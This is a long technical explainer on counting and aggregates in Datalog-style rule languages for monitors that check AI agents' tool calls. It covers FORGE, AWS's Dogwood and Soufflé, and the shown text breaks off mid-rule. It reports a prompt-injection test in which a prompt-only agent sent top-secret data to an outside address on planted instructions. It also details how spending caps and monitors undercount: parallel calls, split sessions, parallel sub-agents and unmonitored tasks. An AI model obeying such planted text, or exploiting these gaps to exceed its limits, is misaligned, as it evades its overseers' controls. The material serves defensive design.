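# Aggregation and Counting in Rule Languages for Tool-Call Traces

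## Tool-call traces, rules, and why counting has to be added

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software. It can delete a file, send money or query a database by issuing a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function. People who deploy agents often want to limit these actions. Some limits, such as "at most three deletions an hour" or "spend no more than $1,000", cover a series of calls rather than a single one. A rule language expresses such limits in a form that a program can enforce. To enforce these two, the program has to count the agent's past deletions or add up its past spending, and the simplest rule languages have no way to do this.

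A monitor is a program that applies the rules from outside the agent. It receives each tool call before the call takes effect and either releases or refuses it. It bases this decision on the trace, which is the record of events in the agent's run, including calls, results and messages. The alternative is to write the limit into the agent's instructions and trust the model to comply. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, using an agent with access to classified files and an email tool. They gave the agent a document containing planted instructions to send top-secret data to an outside address. With only a prompt forbidding leaks, the agent sent the data in all five trials. With a monitor, it never did under any of the three rule configurations they tried. Five trials is a small number, but the difference follows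 from the design, since the monitor's decision does not depend on how the model interprets the document.

### A trace as a table of facts

Suppose an agent requests four transfers under a $1,000 cap on the whole run. A total of exactly $1,000 is acceptable, and refused attempts still count toward the total.

| Request | Amount | Minute | Total of attempts so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
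| A | $400 | 0 | $400 | allow |
| B | $400 | 4 | $800 | allow |
| C | $300 | 9 | $1,100 | refuse |
| D | $150 | 10 | $1,250 | refuse |

The first three columns are what the monitor records. The last two are what somebody has to compute. In a rule language each recorded row becomes a fact, written as the name of a relation followed by its values:

```
transfer("A", 400, 0).    next("A", "B").
transfer("B", 400, 4).    next("B", "C").
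transfer("C", 300, 9).    next("C", "D").
transfer("D", 150, 10).
```

The `next` facts record which request directly followed which.

### Datalog

Datalog is a rule language that derives new facts from recorded ones. Its notation varies from one system to another; the examples here follow Soufflé, an open-source Datalog engine, without the type declarations that Soufflé also requires. A rule has a conclusion on the left, the sign `:-` for "if", and conditions on the right, with commas for "and":

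```
before(x, y) :- next(x, y).
before(x, z) :- before(x, y), next(y, z).
```

The letters x, y and z are variables, which stand for any value. By the first rule, one request comes before another if the other directly follows it. The second rule extends this by one step: if x comes before y, and z directly follows y, then x comes before z. Here `before` is both the conclusion and one of the conditions, which makes the rule recursive. (Comparing the minutes would give the same order in this trace, but it would fail for two requests in the same minute.)

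Krötzsch, in *Modern Datalog*, describes evaluation as a repeated sweep over the facts. Write D for the recorded facts and T(I) for every conclusion that the rules yield in one sweep over a set of facts I. The engine then computes

T⁰ = D, Tⁱ⁺¹ = T(Tⁱ) ∪ D

and stops when a sweep adds nothing. On the trace, the first sweep derives that A comes before B, B before C and C before D. The second adds A before C and B before D, and the third adds A before D. A fourth sweep finds nothing new. That state is the fixpoint, and its contents are the program's result.

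The process must stop because a conclusion may contain only variables that also occur in the conditions, so rules cannot create new values. Four requests form at most 16 ordered pairs, so `before` can hold at most 16 facts. More generally, Krötzsch shows that for a fixed set of rules, the number of derived facts grows at most polynomially with the number of recorded facts, and that the order in which the engine applies the rules does not affect the result.

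Many policies also depend on something not having happened, and for that Datalog needs negation. In Soufflé an exclamation mark means "not", and an underscore marks a value that does not matter:

```
hasLater(x) :- before(x, y).
latest(x) :- transfer(x, _, _), !hasLater(x).
```

With all four requests in the trace, these rules derive that D is the latest transfer. A minute earlier, before D arrived, they would have derived that C was the latest, so adding D removed a conclusion. This can happen because the rules use negation. Datalog without negation is monotone, meaning that new facts can add conclusions but never remove them.

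Negation also makes the order of evaluation important. If an engine tested `!hasLater("A")` before deriving `hasLater("A")`, it would wrongly conclude that A is the latest transfer. The standard remedy is to arrange the relations in numbered layers, or strata. The relation in a rule's conclusion must have a number at least as high as that of every relation in a plain condition, and strictly higher than that of every relation in a negated one. Here `transfer` and `next` can take 0, `before` and `hasLater` 1, and `latest` 2. The engine brings each layer to its fixpoint before starting the next, so a fact that is missing when a negated condition is tested cannot be derived later.

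Some programs can't be numbered this way. If one rule allows a transfer unless it is refused, and another refuses a transfer unless it is allowed, each relation would need a higher number than the other. Krötzsch works through a pair of rules with the same shape, in which an underage person is any human who is not an adult and an adult is any human who is not underage. An engine that applies both rules at once classifies Alice as both in the first sweep and as neither in the second, and alternates without end. An engine that applies the rules one at a time keeps the result of whichever rule it applies first. In a monitor, whether a $400 transfer is allowed would then depend on the order of two lines in a file. Stratified negation, the form of negation that the layers permit, excludes such programs from the start.

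Many practical rules need only order and negation. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the CLAUDE.md and AGENT.md files in which software developers write standing instructions for coding agents. The sample came from public GitHub repositories created or actively maintained in 2026, excluding inactive projects, stubs, repositories without code and those with fake popularity ratings. Of the remaining repositories, 90% had rules about sequence, such as not committing code before running the tests, and over 40% had nested or conditional rules. A monitor can enforce the commit rule without arithmetic by refusing a commit if the trace contains no earlier test run. The paper does not give the sample size or a separate figure for limits on counts or sums. Its result is a good reason to give monitors a memory, but it does not show how often they would need to calculate with what they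 store.

### Numbers without arithmetic

Plain Datalog can enforce a limit on a count, in a way. A run contains more than three deletions exactly when it contains four different ones, and a rule can describe four different deletions:

```
tooMany() :- deletion(w), deletion(x), deletion(y), deletion(z),
             w != x, w != y, w != z, x != y, x != z, y != z.
```

Each of the four variables stands for one deletion event, and the six inequalities require these events to be distinct. Without the inequalities, a single deletion would satisfy the whole rule. Inequality doesn't really extend the language, since it can be defined using stratified negation.

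The problem is that the rule grows quickly with the limit. A limit of k needs k + 1 variables and an inequality for every pair of them, or k(k + 1)/2 inequalities. For a limit of 100, that is 101 variables and 5,050 inequalities. If the events have an order, a chain of 100 comparisons is enough, with the first deletion before the second, the second before the third, and so on. The chain also saves the engine from finding redundant matches. Four deletions satisfy the rule above in 24 ways, one for each assignment of events to variables, but they satisfy the ordered version in only one.

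A rule with 101 variables would be hard to maintain, though a script could generate it. The more serious limitation is that the rule gives only a yes or no about one fixed number. It can't be used to find out that an agent has used 47 of its 100 deletions. Because the limit is built into the number of variables, changing it from 100 to 120 means writing another rule, and the limit can't be taken from a fact, such as a user's quota in a table.

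No plain rule can solve this problem, because pure Datalog treats numbers as labels. It can copy the value 400 from a condition to a conclusion, but it cannot compute a new value from existing ones. The totals 1,100 and 1,250 do not appear in the recorded facts, so plain rules cannot derive them. The number 4 does appear, as the minute of request B, but nothing connects that label with the number of transfers.

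Sums are even harder to express, because the number of events needed to break a limit is not fixed. Three transfers break the $1,000 cap in the running trace, but one transfer of $1,001 or 1,001 transfers of a dollar each would also break it. Even if rules could add, the author would need one rule for a single transfer, another for two, and so on up to 1,001, assuming amounts in whole dollars. The last of these rules would contain 500,500 inequalities. If the agent can send cents, the author would need 100,001 rules.

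There is a neater way to use addition, which is to carry a running total along the trace:

```
total("A", 400).
total(y, s + m) :- next(x, y), total(x, s), transfer(y, m, _).
```

This derives 400, 800, 1,100 and 1,250, as in the table, but it works only because the four requests form a single sequence with a known start. A separate total for each user would need a separate sequence of `next` facts for each user, and somebody would have to keep those sequences unbroken. Addition inside a recursive rule also removes the guarantee that evaluation stops. A rule that derives n + 1 from n will run forever, and Krötzsch notes that no general procedure can determine in advance which programs will do so. Most engines, including Soufflé, leave it to whoever writes the rules to avoid this.

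Most rule languages instead add aggregates, which turn a collection of facts into one value, such as a count, sum, minimum or maximum. Summing the `transfer` facts gives 1,250 in one step, without ordering the events or fixing the number of variables, and comparing the total with 1,000 takes one more condition. Like a negated condition, an aggregate is reliable only once its input is complete, since one more transfer would change the result. Rule languages usually ensure this with the same layers, by requiring the conclusion of an aggregate rule to be in a higher layer than every relation in its conditions. The engine then computes the aggregate once, after those relations are complete. A rule whose conclusion feeds back into its own count breaks this requirement and raises further difficulties.

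### The price of aggregates

Aggregates make a rule language more useful but its rules harder to analyse. *Datalog aggregates*, a short design proposal for Congress, the policy service of the OpenStack cloud platform, is an early statement of this trade-off in a policy setting. It proposes adding sum, count, minimum, maximum and average to Congress's Datalog dialect, because many policies depend on quantities such as the number of virtual machines with a certain property. Its example counts the machines in the web tier of each application. It states that without aggregates "these policies cannot be expressed in Datalog". This claim is slightly too strong for policies that set a fixed limit on a count, as the rule with four variables shows, but it is correct for policies that use the count as a value and for sums and averages.

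They considered leaving aggregates out, which would keep the algorithms for reasoning about policies simpler. They expected aggregates to take more computing time and to make it harder to reason about a policy while its data are still unknown. That kind of reasoning lets an administrator check rules before any agent runs. Palumbo and colleagues list some of its uses: finding contradictions between rules that allow and rules that deny, spotting redundant rules, and working out when a sensitive action would go through.

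Checking whether one rule makes another redundant is harder when the rules use sums than when they use counts. Suppose one rule blocks further deletions once there are more than three, and another does so once there are more than four. If the rules use a separate variable for each event, a checker can establish that the second is redundant by comparing patterns, since any five different deletions include four different ones. If the rules compare sums of money with a cap, the checker has to handle totals over an unknown number of unknown amounts. It also has to account for whether refunds can appear as negative amounts, since a total that has passed the cap could then fall below it again.

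OpenStack chose to include aggregates, reasoning that a ban would take the choice away from users who were willing to accept the drawbacks, while users who wrote no aggregates would lose little by having them available. That argument is sound for a single author's rules, but it is weaker when many people contribute to one policy, because a single aggregate rule can complicate the analysis of the whole set.

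### FORGE and Dogwood

The monitor in the experiment with the planted instructions is FORGE, which Palumbo and colleagues first released under the name PCAS. FORGE stores messages, tool calls and results as the nodes of a graph, with an edge from each event to any later event that may depend on it. When the agent attempts an action, FORGE turns the action, the identity of the user behind it and the relevant part of the graph into facts, and Soufflé derives what follows from them. FORGE blocks the action if a denial follows, even if a permission does too. A recursive rule shaped like `before` carries a mark of untrusted origin along the edges, however many steps lie between a suspicious document and an outgoing email. Because every action has to wait for this check, Palumbo and colleagues required a language whose evaluation always ends. In their customer-service tests, with 32 agents running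 at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor. They define their policy language as Datalog with stratified negation, and the definition does not include aggregates. Soufflé does support them, so a spending cap in this design depends on an engine feature outside the defined language.

Dogwood is an open-source language for governing agents' actions. AWS released it in August 2026 and built it on Cedar, an existing policy language whose rules permit or forbid a request. Cedar evaluates each request alone, so the same request always gets the same answer, whatever the agent did in between. Dogwood adds conditions on past events. *Temporal policies*, AWS's documentation for its AgentCore service, includes a sample rule that permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved a sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the previous hour. Other conditions count matching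 events or sum their amounts over a period. The history belongs to a session, the group of events that the monitor treats as one record. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter evaluates the condition using the event history and places the result in a field that accompanies the request, and Cedar then makes the final decision.

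Cedar presents a broader form of the trade-off that OpenStack faced. Its automated tools for analysing a set of policies do not support conditions on past events, whether or not the conditions involve a number. According to InfoQ, the Dogwood team gave this as the reason for building a separate language instead of extending Cedar. A team can stay with Cedar and keep the analysis if its rules concern only single requests, but it has to give up the analysis for any policy set that contains a spending cap.

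## Turning a written limit into one that can be computed

Aggregates let a rule language count, but somebody still has to decide what it should count. "At most three deletions" and "spend no more than $1,000" sound exact, yet two careful people could turn either sentence into rules that refuse different calls. A compiler cannot choose between them. AWS offers a tool that translates written policies into Dogwood, and AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that validation can show a rule to be well formed without showing that it expresses what its author meant. The author has to settle at least these points:

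| Choice | "At most three deletions" | "No more than $1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | calls, files or distinct files | dollars or cents, and through which tools |
| Group key | per user, per agent or per folder | per user, per agent or per recipient |
| Pending call | counted or left out | added or left out |
| Boundary | refuse the third or the fourth | refuse or allow a total of exactly $1,000 |
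| Event | attempts or completed deletions | attempted or completed payments |
| Span | the whole run or the last hour | the whole run or the last day |

In Dogwood, the cap on the running trace could look like this, for a tool named `transfer`:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"transfer", resource)
when temporal {
  exists (s: Long).
    (sum m for (m: Long), (t: Timepoint).
       where (formerly within 24h
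         (AgentCore::Action::"transfer"::request{
            eventResource: resource, input.amount: m } && tp(t)))) == s
    && s > 1000
};
```

The unit is `input.amount`, the word `request` selects attempts, and `> 1000` sets the boundary. The run lasts ten minutes, so a 24-hour window covers all of it. The variable `t` is an event's position in the history, and it distinguishes A from B, which are both for $400. Changing any of these parts gives a valid rule with a different meaning.

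### The unit

If an agent passes a deletion tool 500 files in each call, a limit of three calls lets it delete 1,500 files. A limit of three files would block the first call. Four attempts to delete the same temporary file would exceed the call limit but count as only one distinct file. The right unit depends on the limit's purpose, so a limit meant to prevent data loss should count files, while one meant to protect a server from overload can count calls.

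The monitor can count only what the recorded event contains. In AgentCore, the field that a rule sums is an input of the call, according to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*. A rule cannot sum a list of 500 file names, and some products cannot even refer to the elements of a list. One of these is PolicyLayer, which checks tool calls before forwarding them. Its documentation advises users to put the value they need into a named field. For deletions this could be a `fileCount` argument. But the model fills in the arguments and could declare one file while deleting 500, so the tool would have to reject any call whose count did not match its list.

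If a delete call names a folder or a pattern such as `*.log`, the number of files can't be determined from the request. The tool's response may include it, but by then the files are gone. Giving the agent only a tool that deletes one file per call is often simpler, because the number of calls then equals the number of files.

Counting distinct values requires a different operator from counting events. InfoQ lists `count_distinct_within` among Dogwood's operators, alongside the ordinary count. The difference is easy to miss in approval rules. AWS gives an example rule that permits an action after at least two qualifying events, and cautions that the count does not show whether they came from different people. One manager who approves twice would satisfy a rule meant to require two managers.

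A monetary limit has to use the same unit as the tool's amount. If a transfer tool takes its amount in cents, `> 1000` sets a cap of ten dollars. The rule's author also has to find every tool that spends money. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a private banking agent with a $60,000 cap on trades. The cap governs the tool `execute_trade`, but the agent also has `rebalance_portfolio`, which takes an amount and shifts a client's holdings. The bank has to decide whether rebalancing counts toward the cap, because the written limit, "no session can exceed $60,000 in total trade value", doesn't specify this.

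### The group key

"No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three to one account. AWS uses this sentence to show that a written rule has to name the field that links events. Its refund example allows three attempts per hour against the same account. The rule counts only earlier refunds whose account matches the one in the pending call, so an agent could still attempt three refunds on each of ten accounts.

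Suppose that in the running trace, transfers A and C go to one recipient and B and D go to another. With a separate $1,000 cap for each recipient, the totals are $700 and $550, so the monitor allows all four transfers and the agent sends $1,250. This may be acceptable for a rule against overpaying a supplier, but it does not limit the agent's total spending, because an agent that can choose recipients can send up to another $1,000 to each new one. A cap on total spending needs a grouping key that the agent does not control, such as the authenticated user.

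A rule may have a key even when none is visible. AgentCore evaluates each rule against the history of a single session and requires every event pattern to include `eventResource: resource`, which restricts the match to the gateway that handles the pending request. (A gateway is the point through which the agent's calls reach the tools.) An agent that can spend through two gateways therefore has two totals, even though the rule above names neither a user nor a gateway.

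### The pending call and the boundary

AWS's documented rate limit forbids a transfer when the number of transfer requests in the last five minutes is greater than three. AWS specifies that the count includes the pending request whenever a rule refers to the same action it governs, so the monitor allows the first three transfers and refuses the fourth. Someone who assumed that the count covered only past calls would have written "at least three" for the same limit, and AgentCore would then have refused the third transfer.

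| | Refuse if count > 3 | Refuse if count ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pending call included | refuses the fourth | refuses the third |
| Pending call left out | refuses the fifth | refuses the fourth |

Two of the four combinations implement "at most three" because each call adds exactly one to the count. Sums are different because amounts vary. A and B total $800, so a rule that compares only the past total with $1,000 allows C, which raises the total to $1,100. Changing "more than" to "at least" doesn't help, because $800 is below the cap either way. The rule would also allow a $50,000 transfer at that point. A sum that leaves out the pending call is safe only if the rule adds the pending amount before comparing.

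The choice between `>=` and `>` matters when a total exactly equals the limit. AWS's documented budget rule forbids a transfer if the sum, including that transfer, is at least 3,000. With transfers of 1,000 each, the monitor refuses the third, which would bring the total to exactly 3,000. This matches AWS's description of the rule as applying when the total reaches the threshold, but a policy of "spend no more than $3,000" would allow that transfer and needs `> 3000`. The running trace would not reveal the wrong comparison in a $1,000 cap. Its totals are 400, 800, 1,100 and 1,250, so both comparisons give the same four decisions. If C were for $200, the total would be exactly $1,000 and the decisions would differ.

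The $60,000 cap in AWS's banking example has several of these faults. The printed rule adds up the `cost` argument of requests to `get_market_price`, which looks up a share price, so the total excludes earlier trades. It also excludes the pending trade, because AgentCore includes the pending call only when a rule counts the action it governs. In AWS's table of expected results, a $30,000 trade fails after $37,000 of earlier trades, but the printed rule uses neither figure. The rule also requires a total below 60,000, while the written policy allows exactly 60,000. A similar rule in the AWS documentation adds up requests for the same transfer action that it permits, which corrects the first two faults but still excludes a total equal to the limit.

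### Request, response and error events

A limit on "transfers" may refer to what the agent tried to do or to what it did. Dogwood separates these by recording up to three kinds of event for each call. A request event contains the call's inputs. When the tool succeeds, the monitor records a response event with the inputs and the tool's outputs. When a policy refuses the call or the tool fails, the monitor records an error event with only the inputs. A rule can refer to past responses and errors, but the decision is always made on a request.

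Assuming that the tool carries out A and B without trouble, the running trace leaves these amounts in the history:

| Call | Request | Response | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | $400 | |
| B | $400 | $400 | |
| C | $300 | | $300 |
| D | $150 | | $150 |
| Total | $1,250 | $800 | $450 |

The table gives C and D a request event even though the monitor refused them, but AWS's wording leaves some doubt about this. AWS states that a request event is "recorded for each authorized request", which could mean every request that goes through authorization or only those that pass. The first reading fits better with the rate limit, where the count includes a request that the monitor has not yet decided. AWS's guide to translating written policies also says explicitly that a refund still counts against the limit if a policy denied it or the tool failed. However, in the description of the banking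 agent, the gateway adds an action to the history only after successful execution. The guide's statement should probably take precedence because it directly addresses whether refused calls count, and it means that a refused call leaves both a request and an error.

An author who depends on the answer can check it with the running trace. If C leaves a request event, D brings the total to $1,250 and fails; otherwise D brings it to $950 and passes. The test has to run with enforcement on. AgentCore's log-only mode records what a policy would decide without blocking anything, so C would go through and leave a request event under either reading.

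AWS recommends matching attempts (requests) for rate limits and spending caps, and outcomes (responses) for rules about order, such as "verify the caller's identity before a transfer". An order rule usually needs the outcome because an attempted identity check may have failed. AWS's example of a cool-down rule, which forbids a transfer within one minute of the last completed one, also has to match responses. If it matched requests, each new transfer would match its own request event, and the monitor would refuse every transfer.

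Error events are of limited use for working out what went wrong, because the same kind of event covers both a refusal by the monitor and a failure in the tool. A rule that counts errors to detect an agent probing its limits would also count errors from a bank whose server is down.

### Three transfers at once

For spending caps, the choice between counting requests and counting responses also affects security. AWS's announcement of Dogwood, as InfoQ reports it, gives the example of an agent with a $5,000 cap that issues three $2,000 transfers at once. All three reach the monitor before any has finished.

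| Transfer | Sum of requests | Sum of responses |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000 | $0 |
| Second | $4,000 | $0 |
| Third | $6,000 | $0 |

A rule that sums requests refuses the third transfer, but one that sums responses allows all three because none has completed yet, and the agent sends $6,000. Adding the amount of the transfer being checked to the sum of responses would not fix this, because the total would come to only $2,000 each time. The two rules differ by a single word, and they give identical results in any test that sends one transfer at a time and waits for it to finish.

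Current agents routinely make parallel tool calls, so this can happen without an attacker. An agent that makes its calls in sequence can still run into a smaller version of the problem. AWS notes that the response event enters the history shortly after the call completes, and advises clients to wait for that event before sending a request that depends on it. A second transfer sent immediately after the first could arrive before the first transfer's response event is in the history.

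Summing requests closes the gap but also counts money that never moved. After the three transfers above, the requests total $6,000, and every further transfer fails while those requests remain within the window. The agent therefore cannot retry during that time, even if the bank rejected the first two transfers for a technical reason and no money left the account.

### Reserving the amount

Payment systems deal with this by reserving money before they spend it, as a hotel does when it places a hold on a guest's card. The monitor keeps two figures for each budget: S, the amount that completed calls have spent, and R, the amount reserved for calls still in progress. It admits a call for amount m only if

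S + R + m ≤ cap

and then adds m to R. If the call succeeds, the monitor moves m from R to S. If the call fails, the monitor subtracts m from R, which makes the money available again.

The first two of the three transfers reserve $4,000. The third would bring the total to $6,000, so the monitor refuses it and reserves nothing. If the first transfer then fails at the bank, R drops to $2,000, and the agent can try the third again. Completed and pending transfers together never exceed $5,000. On the running trace, this method would refuse C but admit D at $950, because a refused call holds no reservation. A rule author who wants refused attempts to use up the budget has to count them separately.

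PolicyLayer documents a version of this method. It reserves quota before it forwards a call and returns the quota if the tool reports a failure. A call may fall under several limits, such as a cap on the number of transfers and another on their value. If it fits within the first limit but not the second, PolicyLayer refuses it and cancels the reservation under the first. Otherwise, each call refused for its value would use up one of the agent's permitted transfers.

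Releasing a reserved amount when a call fails is safe only if the call had no effect. A timeout doesn't show whether the bank moved the money. If the transfer went through, releasing the reservation lets the agent overspend, and if it failed, never releasing the reservation locks part of the budget needlessly. For a hard cap, the monitor should hold the reservation until it learns the outcome from the bank. A call can also fail partway. For example, a call to delete 500 files may report an error after deleting 300, and a monitor that releases all 500 would then allow up to 300 deletions over the limit. The tool has to report how much it completed so that the monitor can release only the rest.

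### Checking and recording in one step

Summed requests and reservations both fail if two copies of the monitor can read the same total before either writes to it. Suppose the first $2,000 transfer is on record, and the second and third arrive at different servers. Each server reads $2,000, adds its own $2,000, correctly finds that $4,000 is below the cap, and approves. Both then record their transfer, and the total is $6,000.

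The remedy is to make the check and the recording atomic, which means that no other request can read or change the total between them. In a database, a single conditional update can do both:

```
UPDATE budget SET used = used + 2000
WHERE id = 'agent-7' AND used + 2000 <= 5000;
```

If the update changes one row, the monitor releases the call. If it changes none, the budget was too small and the monitor refuses the call. Reading `used` in a separate query before the update would bring the race back.

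AgentCore instead handles at most one authorization request at a time for each session. Since the total includes the pending request, the second transfer is already in the history when the monitor checks the third. This makes the check atomic, but the gateway can still approve the second transfer while the bank is processing the first, so a rule that sums responses would fail here too.

Processing requests one at a time is also slower, so AWS recommends that customers keep sessions as narrow as possible. Narrow sessions weaken a spending cap, because each new session starts its total at zero. If a company splits a busy agent's work into ten sessions to avoid a queue, the agent can spend up to ten times the cap in total.

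### Agents that work in parallel

So far every event has had a definite place in one sequence, but a system of several agents may have no such sequence. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a run as partly ordered. One event happens before another if the same agent or tool produced it earlier, if the second event's producer had already received the first as a message, or if the first is a tool call and the second is its result. These links combine into chains, and two events with no chain between them are concurrent, whatever their timestamps.

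When the FORGE monitor decides on an action, it checks the action's backward slice, meaning all events that happened before the action in this sense. That is the right history for tracking influence. For example, if one sub-agent has read a malicious document and another has never received anything derived from it, the second sub-agent's email is not suspect. A budget needs a different history, because money spent by a parallel sub-agent counts against it whether or not the spending influenced the pending call.

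Suppose a coordinating agent splits work between two sub-agents. The first requests transfers A and then C, for a total of $700. The second requests B and then D, for $550. A rule that sums the transfers in each call's backward slice gets at most $700, so the monitor allows all four, even though their $1,250 total exceeds the cap by $250. If the coordinator later reads both results and requests a transfer of its own, that call's slice contains all four earlier transfers and the monitor refuses it, but the $1,250 has already been sent.

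The excess grows with the number of branches. If the cap is c and the agents have spent s before the work splits into k branches, each branch can spend a further c − s, so the total can reach s + k(c − s). With a $1,000 cap, $400 spent before the split and three branches, the total can reach $2,200.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on one system of this kind, MALADE, in which five specialised agents query a database of drug labels at the same time. Their policy requires each agent to obtain approval before reading the labels, and approval given to one instance of an agent does not carry over to the next. FORGE blocked 40 attempts in 15 trials because every delegation began a new agent session and needed fresh approval. Starting again with each session makes the approval rule stricter, but it would make a budget with the same key looser, since every delegation would begin with a full allowance.

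A cap in FORGE should therefore sum over all recorded transfers instead of the backward slice. Soufflé, the engine inside FORGE, can compute this sum, but the total will omit any transfer the engine has not received. FORGE runs several copies of the engine, called workers, and each keeps its own copy of the event graph in memory. A separate service records events and sends every update to the workers with an increasing sequence number. When an agent attempts an action, the query includes the sequence number at which the last event in the action's backward slice was on record. The worker waits until its copy of the graph has reached that number before it evaluates the rules.

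This wait guarantees that the slice is complete, as rules about influence require. It doesn't guarantee that a worker has received every event in parallel branches, which depends on timing. Two workers can decide on parallel transfers at the same moment, each without the other's transfer in its graph. A sum over all the events a worker has received can therefore be too low, even when it is higher than a sum over the slice. A hard cap that applies across parallel agents needs a shared reservation, such as the database update above, in addition to the event graph.

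Palumbo and colleagues also admit a gap in the guarantee for the slice. FORGE records events at particular methods in the agent's software, and the protocol assumes that a method's events are recorded before anything else can use them. If a method starts several tasks that send messages, and FORGE does not monitor those tasks directly, FORGE may evaluate a query before the graph is complete. Under a spending cap, a missing transfer can only lower the total, so the monitor could allow a call that it should have refused. By contrast, extra links in the graph add events to the slice and can only raise the total.

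AWS's gateway avoids a partial order by putting a session's requests into a single sequence, so sub-agents that share a session and a user also share a total. This works only while an identity token travels with every request. AgentCore passes the token automatically between its own components, but customers must forward it themselves through any other component, such as another company's gateway. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's roadmap includes policies for handoffs and locks between agents. AWS also released a preview of Greenlight, a service that drafts policies for AgentCore and shows which recorded calls a proposed change would block. Greenlight's support for multi-agent systems is only planned, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026).

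## Writing the count in Soufflé and similar engines

Once an author has settled what a limit counts, the rule itself takes only a few lines. In Soufflé, the Datalog engine inside FORGE, the $1,000 cap on the running trace looks like this:

```
total(s) :- s = sum m : { transfer(_, m, _) }.
deny(x)  :- pending(x), total(s), s > 1000.
```

The relation `total` holds the sum of the amounts in all `transfer` facts, and `pending` holds the request the monitor is checking. That request already has a `transfer` fact, so the total includes it. The total is 400 when A is pending and 800 when B is pending, and Soufflé derives no denial in either case. When C is pending, the total is 1,100 and Soufflé derives `deny("C")`.

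Small changes to these two lines can produce a rule that Soufflé rejects, or one that it accepts but that limits something else. The second is worse because there is no error message.

### Why a sum has to wait

Suppose the agent can also spend money through a purchasing tool, and C is a purchase instead of a transfer. The cap then needs a relation that collects both kinds of spending:

```
spend(x, m) :- transfer(x, m, _).
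spend(x, m) :- purchase(x, m, _).
total(s)    :- s = sum m : { spend(_, m) }.
deny(x)     :- pending(x), total(s), s > 1000.
```

If an engine computed the sum after collecting the transfers but before collecting the purchases, it would sum only A and B, derive a total of 800 and permit C. Recomputing the sum later would add `total(1100)` without removing `total(800)`, so a rule that permits requests while the total is at most 1,000 would still match the old total.

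A sum therefore has to wait for a finished relation, as a negated condition does, which is why Zucker, in *Aggregates, Lattices, and Subsumption*, calls aggregation a relative of negation. The layers for this cap are:

```
layer 2     total ----> deny
              ^ sum
layer 1     spend
              ^
layer 0     transfer    purchase    pending
```

`total` sums `spend`, so it must be in a higher layer than `spend`. `deny` uses `total` in a plain condition, so the two can share a layer. Soufflé finishes `spend` before it computes `total`, regardless of the order of the lines in the file.

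Krötzsch places the conclusion of an aggregate rule above all of its conditions, but that definition is for engines where the aggregate appears in the conclusion. The lecture slides *Advanced Features of Datalog* (Krötzsch, 2025) give a looser version, in which only the relations being aggregated over must be below the conclusion. In Soufflé, these are the relations inside the braces.

The engine works out the layer numbers, so the programmer doesn't have to write them. To check a program by hand, you can draw an arrow from each relation in a rule's conditions to the relation in its conclusion, marking the arrow if the condition is negated or inside an aggregate. The program has valid layers exactly when no loop of arrows contains a marked one. All valid numberings give the same result.

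A common way to create such a loop is to exclude refused requests from the count by adding `!deny(x)` to the rules for `spend`. Then `spend` must be above `deny`, `deny` must be at or above `total`, and `total` must be above `spend`. No ordering satisfies all three constraints, so Soufflé rejects the program, although a few engines, such as Clingo, accept such loops.

### Count, sum, min and max

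With all four requests in the trace, Soufflé's aggregates give these results:

| Expression | Result |
|---|---|
| `count : { transfer(_, _, _) }` | 4 |
| `sum m : { transfer(_, m, _) }` | 1,250 |
| `min m : { transfer(_, m, _) }` | 150 |
| `max m : { transfer(_, m, _) }` | 400 |

The part before the colon is the value to aggregate. `count` has none, because it counts the ways to satisfy the conditions in the braces. The sum adds one amount for each matching row, so it includes both $400 transfers. According to Soufflé's manual page *Aggregates*, the value can also be a calculation. If the tool recorded whole dollars and the cap were in cents, `sum m * 100` would convert the amounts to cents and add them.

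The braces are optional around a single condition and necessary around several. They can contain negation, so a sum can leave out some events:

```
s = sum m : { transfer(x, m, _), !test(x) }
```

This adds up every transfer that nobody has marked as a test. The relation `test` then has to be in a lower layer too.

### One total for each user

The running trace doesn't record who made each request. Suppose Ana made A, B and C, and Ben made D:

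```
by("A", "ana").   by("B", "ana").   by("C", "ana").   by("D", "ben").

userTotal(u, s) :- by(_, u),
                   s = sum m : { by(x, u), transfer(x, m, _) }.
deny(x) :- pending(x), by(x, u), userTotal(u, s), s > 1000.
```

The variable `u` appears both outside and inside the braces. The outer condition `by(_, u)` sets it to Ana and then to Ben, and Soufflé computes a separate sum for each. Ana's total is 1,100 and Ben's is 150, so the monitor refuses C and allows D. The variable `x` appears only inside the braces of that rule, so it ranges over all of a user's requests.

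Soufflé has no keyword for grouping. A variable becomes part of the group key simply because it has a value outside the aggregate, and an author can do this by accident:

```
deny(x) :- pending(x), s = sum m : { transfer(x, m, _) }, s > 1000.
```

The rule's author meant `x` inside the braces to stand for any transfer, but `pending(x)` has already bound it to the request being decided, so the sum covers only that request. The rule is valid, but it limits each transfer to $1,000 instead of limiting the total, and it allows all four requests in the trace. Replacing the inner `x` with an underscore makes the limit apply to the total.

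The opposite mistake is to write `by(x, _)` inside the braces of `userTotal`. Each user's total then includes everyone's transfers, so the monitor rejects Ben's $150 transfer because of what Ana spent.

Grouping is also useful for checking a finished trace. Once all four requests are on record, `total` is 1,250, which does not show what the monitor should have decided about B at minute 4. If the request itself is the group key, Soufflé can compute the total at each decision. This uses the relation `before`, which records the order of the requests:

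```
upTo(x, x) :- transfer(x, _, _).
upTo(x, y) :- before(y, x).
totalAt(x, s) :- transfer(x, _, _),
                 s = sum m : { upTo(x, y), transfer(y, m, _) }.
```

For each request `x`, the sum covers `x` and every request before it. The results are 400, 800, 1,100 and 1,250, with no addition inside a recursive rule.

### When there is nothing to add up

A `count` or `sum` over an empty body gives 0 in Soufflé. `min` and `max` have no sensible value to give, so the condition fails and the whole rule does not apply. That can leave a gap in a rule that forbids something. Suppose a company wants to refuse any transfer more than twice as large as the largest earlier one:

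```
earlier(y, p) :- pending(x), before(y, x), transfer(y, p, _).
deny(x) :- pending(x), transfer(x, m, _),
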